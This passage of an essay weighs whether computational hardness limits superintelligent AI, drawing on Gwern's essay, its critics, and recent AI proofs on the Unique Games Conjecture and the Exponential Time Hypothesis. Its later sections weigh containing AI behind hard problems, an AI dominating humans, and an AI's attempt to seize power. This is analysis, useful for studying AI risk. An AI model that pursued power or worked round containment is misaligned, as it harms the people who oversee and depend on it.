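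Ord expected costs to fall by a factor of about four a year, or a thousandfold in five years, but they fell much faster. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. By then it put the cost of o3's result at about $4,500 a puzzle, so the cost of that level of performance had fallen by a factor of nearly 400 in a year. By Ord's figures, computation itself gets only about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so most of the saving must have come from better models.

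Within a single generation of models, though, most of the improvement came from extra computation. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote answers of the same length, and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long.

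| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The division is less clear than the table suggests, because the training also taught the model to use a longer chain of reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes either about 10,000 times more of this training alone or 100 times more computation per question.

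People may also get more from extra time than machines do. Ord reproduced a 2024 chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which human experts' performance on machine-learning research tasks rose more steeply with extra time than that of several language models. If that still held, an AI would need a larger resource multiplier to keep pace with people the longer they had to work. However, the models on the chart are now two years old, and better training might change the slope.

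Percentage scores raise the same question of scale as Elo. They cannot exceed 100%, so every curve must eventually flatten. A reply to the LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* adds that test writers adjust the difficulty so that models don't reach full marks too soon. The curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI is improving.

Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is less open to that objection because nobody sets its difficulty. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord points out that halving the loss in one well-known set of experiments took about a million times more computation. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he argued that steady gains from exponentially rising inputs can't last and predicted an appreciable slowdown from 2027, though he left room for new methods.

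### Computation or better methods

The contribution of computing power is hard to measure because methods usually improve at the same time. Thompson and colleagues attributed 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power and 12% to everything else. Their paper also cites a study which found that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, needed 480 specialised processors. The 88% is probably too high, because hardware and software improved together over those decades and a comparison across the years attributes some of the gains from software to hardware.

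The gains from extra computing power differ between fields. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computation made three-day temperature forecasts a third of a degree more accurate. At the oil company BP, the same increase was associated with a drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher, partly offset by a fall of 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out. Across the five fields they studied, computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance.

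Better methods account for nearly all the progress on the travelling salesman problem. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues found the shortest tour of 49 American cities by hand. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues solved the 85,900-city instance that Gwern mentions. If each added city had doubled the work, going from 49 to 85,900 cities would have taken 2^85,851 times as much computation, more than any hardware could supply. Both teams instead relaxed the rules of the problem until it became easy, then added constraints to rule out solutions that weren't valid tours. This gives a minimum length for any tour, so a tour of exactly that length must be the shortest. Computation still mattered, since the larger instance took about 136 years of processor time.

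Returns shrink sharply near the optimum. By 2018 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had improved the tour of 1,904,711 cities that Gwern cites, but the gap between its length and the proven lower bound had narrowed only from 0.0474% to about 0.0473%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the bound and not the tour, because a tour can be the shortest possible before anyone can prove it. A difference this small would hardly matter to a delivery company, and Gwern observes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take "truly enormous amounts of computation".

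AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed its success more to data and design than to computation. Naam had listed protein folding among problems that can be exponentially hard. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computation improved predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. On the hardest proteins in CASP, a contest held every two years, AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018 and its successor scored 87 in 2020. At 6.7 points for each tenfold increase, that gain would have required at least 10,000 times more computation. DeepMind instead redesigned the network and trained it for a few weeks on hardware it called modest. The network learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Its task was also easier than the worst cases in the hardness proofs, because evolution favours proteins that fold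 reliably.

Speed alone does little for mathematical proof, where Myhrvold expected hard problems to keep people employed. A five-page proof holds perhaps 15,000 characters. If only two continuations were plausible at each character, a blind search would face 2^15,000 possible texts, and a computer a million times faster could search only 20 characters further. Finding such a proof would require very good guidance about which ideas to try. Training can supply that guidance, but it also takes a great deal of computation. As in Hex, a system that needs little search may already have used far more computation in training.

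## What critics say greater resources cannot do

Gwern's critics generally don't deny that more computation helps. They argue that some tasks would remain infeasible with any amount of computation an AI could have, or that an AI would lack something other than computation. A commenter who studies complexity theory debated the first claim with Gwern on Reddit in 2016. The commenter accepted Gwern's points about constant factors and typical cases, but replied that many problems are hard in practice and that there are also theoretical reasons for their difficulty.

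### Power without omnipotence

One of the commenter's examples was working out who would win a game of Go from a random position with perfect play, and by how much. The commenter would not have been surprised if a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy failed to do this before the heat death of the universe. But an AI doesn't need the answer to beat people, and the commenter expected a superintelligent AI to dominate humans even on hard problems. Gwern grants at the end of his essay that perhaps neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, so he and the commenter hardly disagree about Go.

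Cryptography is a better test because the weaker side can win. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a millionfold advantage in computing power offsets only about 20 extra bits, which a defender can easily add. The commenter argued that two people with simple, dedicated devices could keep their messages secret from a superintelligence. Gwern agreed that an AI could not find a strong key by trial and error, but answered that attackers usually bypass the cipher by exploiting weaknesses in the equipment at either end. The commenter replied that people can then guard the equipment. The dispute was then about how careful people would be, which complexity theory can't settle. The mathematical part of the commenter's argument also depends on unproved assumptions. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because a cipher has to be hard to break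 for typical keys, not just for the hardest ones.

The two disagreed more directly about chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and no amount of computation can replace the missing measurements. Gwern answered that one should predict stable processes and control unstable ones, a maxim he associates with the mathematician John von Neumann. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. But control takes energy and equipment, and the commenter's own example was how the world would respond to an AI's political manoeuvres, which nobody knows how to regulate in this way. Gwern also pointed out that people can't steer such a system either, so they can hardly use it to protect themselves.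 That is a good reply about relative power, but an AI may still fail if its plan depends on an impossible forecast.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take the argument from complex systems much further. They hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the general abilities of a person, is mathematically impossible because neither people nor computers can produce a model that captures the systems that give rise to intelligence. This seems to confuse modelling a mind with matching its performance. Chess programs beat grandmasters without predicting what their opponents' brains will do. Landgrebe and Smith also discount high benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. Leaks cannot explain AI proofs of open problems, which had no published answer to copy.

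The commenter's last example was self-improvement. If people need 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as a human, the commenter argued, that AI might need 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with far more computing power. Gwern replied that the field was progressing well, but that addresses only how quickly people can build such an AI, not how quickly it could improve itself. The commenter's scenario would rule out runaway self-improvement, but it would not refute the greater-resources reply, because an AI can run on more hardware without improving its design.

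### Speed and heuristics

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that AI would become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that it would improve itself exponentially. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a dog with thousands of years to learn might play a decent game, and that an old Intel 286 processor, too slow to recognize live speech, could do so if it ran faster. But the faster processor could do this only because somebody has already written the speech software. Gwern's reply similarly depends on the AI already having a good method that more speed can improve.

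Walsh thought that being good at a task shouldn't lead us to expect an AI to be good at improving its own learning algorithm. He noted that deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning. AI has since found better algorithms for other basic tasks. OpenAI's results of October 2026 include a method that multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, when the previous record was about n^2.37. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but better asymptotic scaling doesn't mean the method is faster at the sizes they use.

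The two also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh pointed out that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, an AI can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms keep shrinking although the total has no limit. But the total grows slowly, passing 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. Neither had data to show which series self-improvement would follow.

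Walsh granted that AI programs often handle problems that are intractable in the worst case by using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he maintained that there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics", and that for some classes of problem a superhuman intelligence could not find even good approximate solutions. Yampolskiy had made a similar argument in 2015. If P ≠ NP, he argued, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better approximations will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. Yampolskiy gives hardware a larger role than Gwern does, and the record on the travelling salesman problem contradicts him, because most of the progress there came from better methods.

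### What the Unique Games theorem rules out

Mathematicians can now say much more precisely how good some approximations can be. In the Max-Cut problem, the task is to split the points of a network into two groups so that the split cuts as many links between points as possible. Assigning each point by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that guarantees about 88% of the best possible cut. It uses semidefinite programming to solve an easier version of the problem, in which each point can take any direction in a high-dimensional space instead of one of two sides. A random slice through the space then divides the points into two groups.

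The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implied that no efficient method could do better. A unique game is a puzzle in which each constraint connects two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because a solver can guess one value and follow the connections. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when even a small share of the constraints must fail. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes it as hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

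On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof produced by an internal model, along with the many other results announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. There is also a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The exact result, given in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), is that for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from puzzles in which at most a share δ can. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.01, an efficient method that could always distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold from those in which at most 1% can would prove that P = NP.

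Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that even slightly beating semidefinite programming is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. OpenAI's model also proved some of these consequences directly, including ones for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover. In Vertex Cover, the task is to choose the fewest points that touch every link. A simple method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary, and guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard.

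Walsh was therefore right about guarantees. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 88% on every network, however clever the AI that designs it. Multiplying resources doesn't change this, because a faster computer runs the same methods with the same guarantees. Exhaustive search can still find the best cut, but extra computation lets it handle networks only a few points larger. Yampolskiy hoped that other kinds of machine, such as quantum computers, would avoid limits of this sort. Aaronson reminds readers at the top of his blog that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution in parallel.

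The theorem limits only the score an AI can guarantee across all possible inputs, so the AI may score above 88% on the networks it actually meets. Hardness proofs turn logic puzzles into specially constructed networks, and ordinary networks can be far easier. In a large, dense network with random links, no split cuts much more than half the links, so even assigning nodes by coin toss comes within a few per cent of the best cut. Similarly, an algorithm from 1976 guarantees only that a travelling salesman's tour will be at most 50% longer than the shortest, but the tour of 1.9 million cities that Gwern cites is within 0.05%. Typical cases aren't always easy, as ciphers show, so measurement may be the only way to find out how well an AI approximates a particular task.

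Later that month OpenAI's model produced a result with the opposite implication. It refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve satisfiability puzzles, a standard family of logic problems, must grow exponentially with their size. But in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new method is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

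### Whether human-like intelligence can be learned

In a 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues used a worst-case argument to claim a formal proof that building systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. If they were right, extra resources would hardly help, because nobody could build the AI meant to use them.

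They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that responds to a situation s in a human-like way more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the human-like ones in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it cannot shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that a reliable way to find such programs would also solve a problem that theorists already consider intractable. The problem is to decide whether some short program predicts every label in a data set or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given that one of the two is true.

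Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof requires the learner to succeed on any data a fast program could generate, but Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Someone who imitates chess players, for example, can rule out every illegal move. Guerzhoy showed that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even make it intractable to learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

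Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against this proof, but it does not show that human-like intelligence is easy to learn, and he doesn't claim that it does. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that the resulting data are hard to learn from. They would also have to account for learning methods that suit particular kinds of data especially well, as convolutional networks suit images.

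### People with computers

Comparing an AI with a single brain may leave out most of its competition. One reader in the Reddit discussion noted that an AI would face people together with all their computing tools. If people keep data centres as large as the AI's, it loses its hardware advantage. Naam made a related point about Intel, whose employees and processors he regarded as a superhuman intelligence already working to improve itself. He expected the first AI smarter than a person to be far less capable than all the people and machines that had built it, including those behind advances in chip-making, and wrote that it would not take over the world.

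The usual reply is that an AI can use hardware more directly than people can. Yampolskiy lists several advantages, including faster internal communication, copying, and the ability to add memory and processors. This matters because, by Amdahl's law, the work people must do at human speed limits how much computers can speed up a project. An AI that also does that work removes the limit, though other slow steps may become the new limit. A company with spare hardware can also copy an AI, which Intel can't do with its best engineer.

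These advantages are smaller if people use AI as a tool. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked the AI model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

Her experience also bears on another disagreement in the Reddit debate. The commenter thought a decent mathematics student could understand any proof with enough work, and that people might therefore understand an AI if it were slowed down enough. Gwern objected that a slowdown of a million times would make such understanding useless. At that rate, a person would need nearly twelve days to follow one second of the AI's thinking. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo,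 who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found the first version of its refutation completely unreadable. He and his colleagues produced a clearer version before the release and planned further work on a proof that people could read in full. This supports the commenter's view that people can catch up, but also Gwern's view that they may do so too late to matter.

### Experiments and data

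Some of the knowledge an AI needs may not be in any computer. In a Hacker News thread on Gwern's essay, a commenter argued that heuristics often need data that only physical experiments can supply. Particle physicists have good algorithms, the commenter wrote, but accelerators take a long time to build, and faster processors don't shorten that time.

Suppose a research project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with a month in the laboratory followed by a month of analysis, for a total of 20 months. If an AI did the analysis instantly, the project would still take ten months, and more computing power would not shorten it further. To finish sooner, the AI would have to run several experiments at once or learn the same things from fewer rounds.

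Simulation could replace some experiments, but the Hacker News commenter doubted that it could replace many, because a Go board has only 361 points while a single skin cell has around 10¹⁴ atoms. An AI that tried to learn military strategy by simulating society from the laws of physics would need more memory than any computer will ever have. But useful simulations rarely model individual atoms. Naam, who is sceptical of brain simulations, notes that engineers simulate bridges and cars accurately without modelling every molecule. They can do this because long experience has shown which details matter. In a new field, an AI might first need experiments to find that out.

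*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, predicts that AI will need far fewer experiments than people do, and notes that machine learning already reduces the number needed in drug development and materials science. When a reader objected that the popular claim is about a superintelligence succeeding on its first attempt, the author replied that ruling this out offers little protection if the AI can try again. That probably depends on the task. An AI may lose little by repeatedly trying to design a material, but a failed attempt to seize power could alert everyone.

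### Hardness as a box

Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research lab, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) that hard problems will contain any AI. He says that results about hardness apply to every solver, however clever, whereas nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Engineers could therefore use hard problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Even if they don't, Adams expects natural hard problems to limit AIs, just as they limit people.

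The deliberate barriers are the more promising half of Adams's argument, since a defender who chooses the problem can make it hard on typical inputs. But such a barrier stops an AI only if the harmful act requires solving the problem, and Adams doesn't explain how to arrange that for anything beyond secret messages. He admits that he has no exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety. Natural hardness offers much less protection, since people face the same computational limits and still built the hydrogen bombs that Adams mentions.

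*10 quick takes about AGI* argues nearly the opposite, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do, for reasons much like Gwern's. It says that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, but suggests that an unbreakable key would be little use to someone whom the AI could destroy along with the computer.

LessWrong commenters talked the poster of Gwern's essay out of a similar claim, and they would find this one too strong. One of them noted that a problem's complexity class correctly suggests that sorting is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, and that exceptions don't make it useless as a heuristic. The poster still held that the class alone usually doesn't settle what an AI can do, and pointed to AlphaFold. Another commenter valued complexity classes mainly as a warning that a method won't scale. For example, no amount of computing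 power will let anyone reach AGI by running naive inference on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another.
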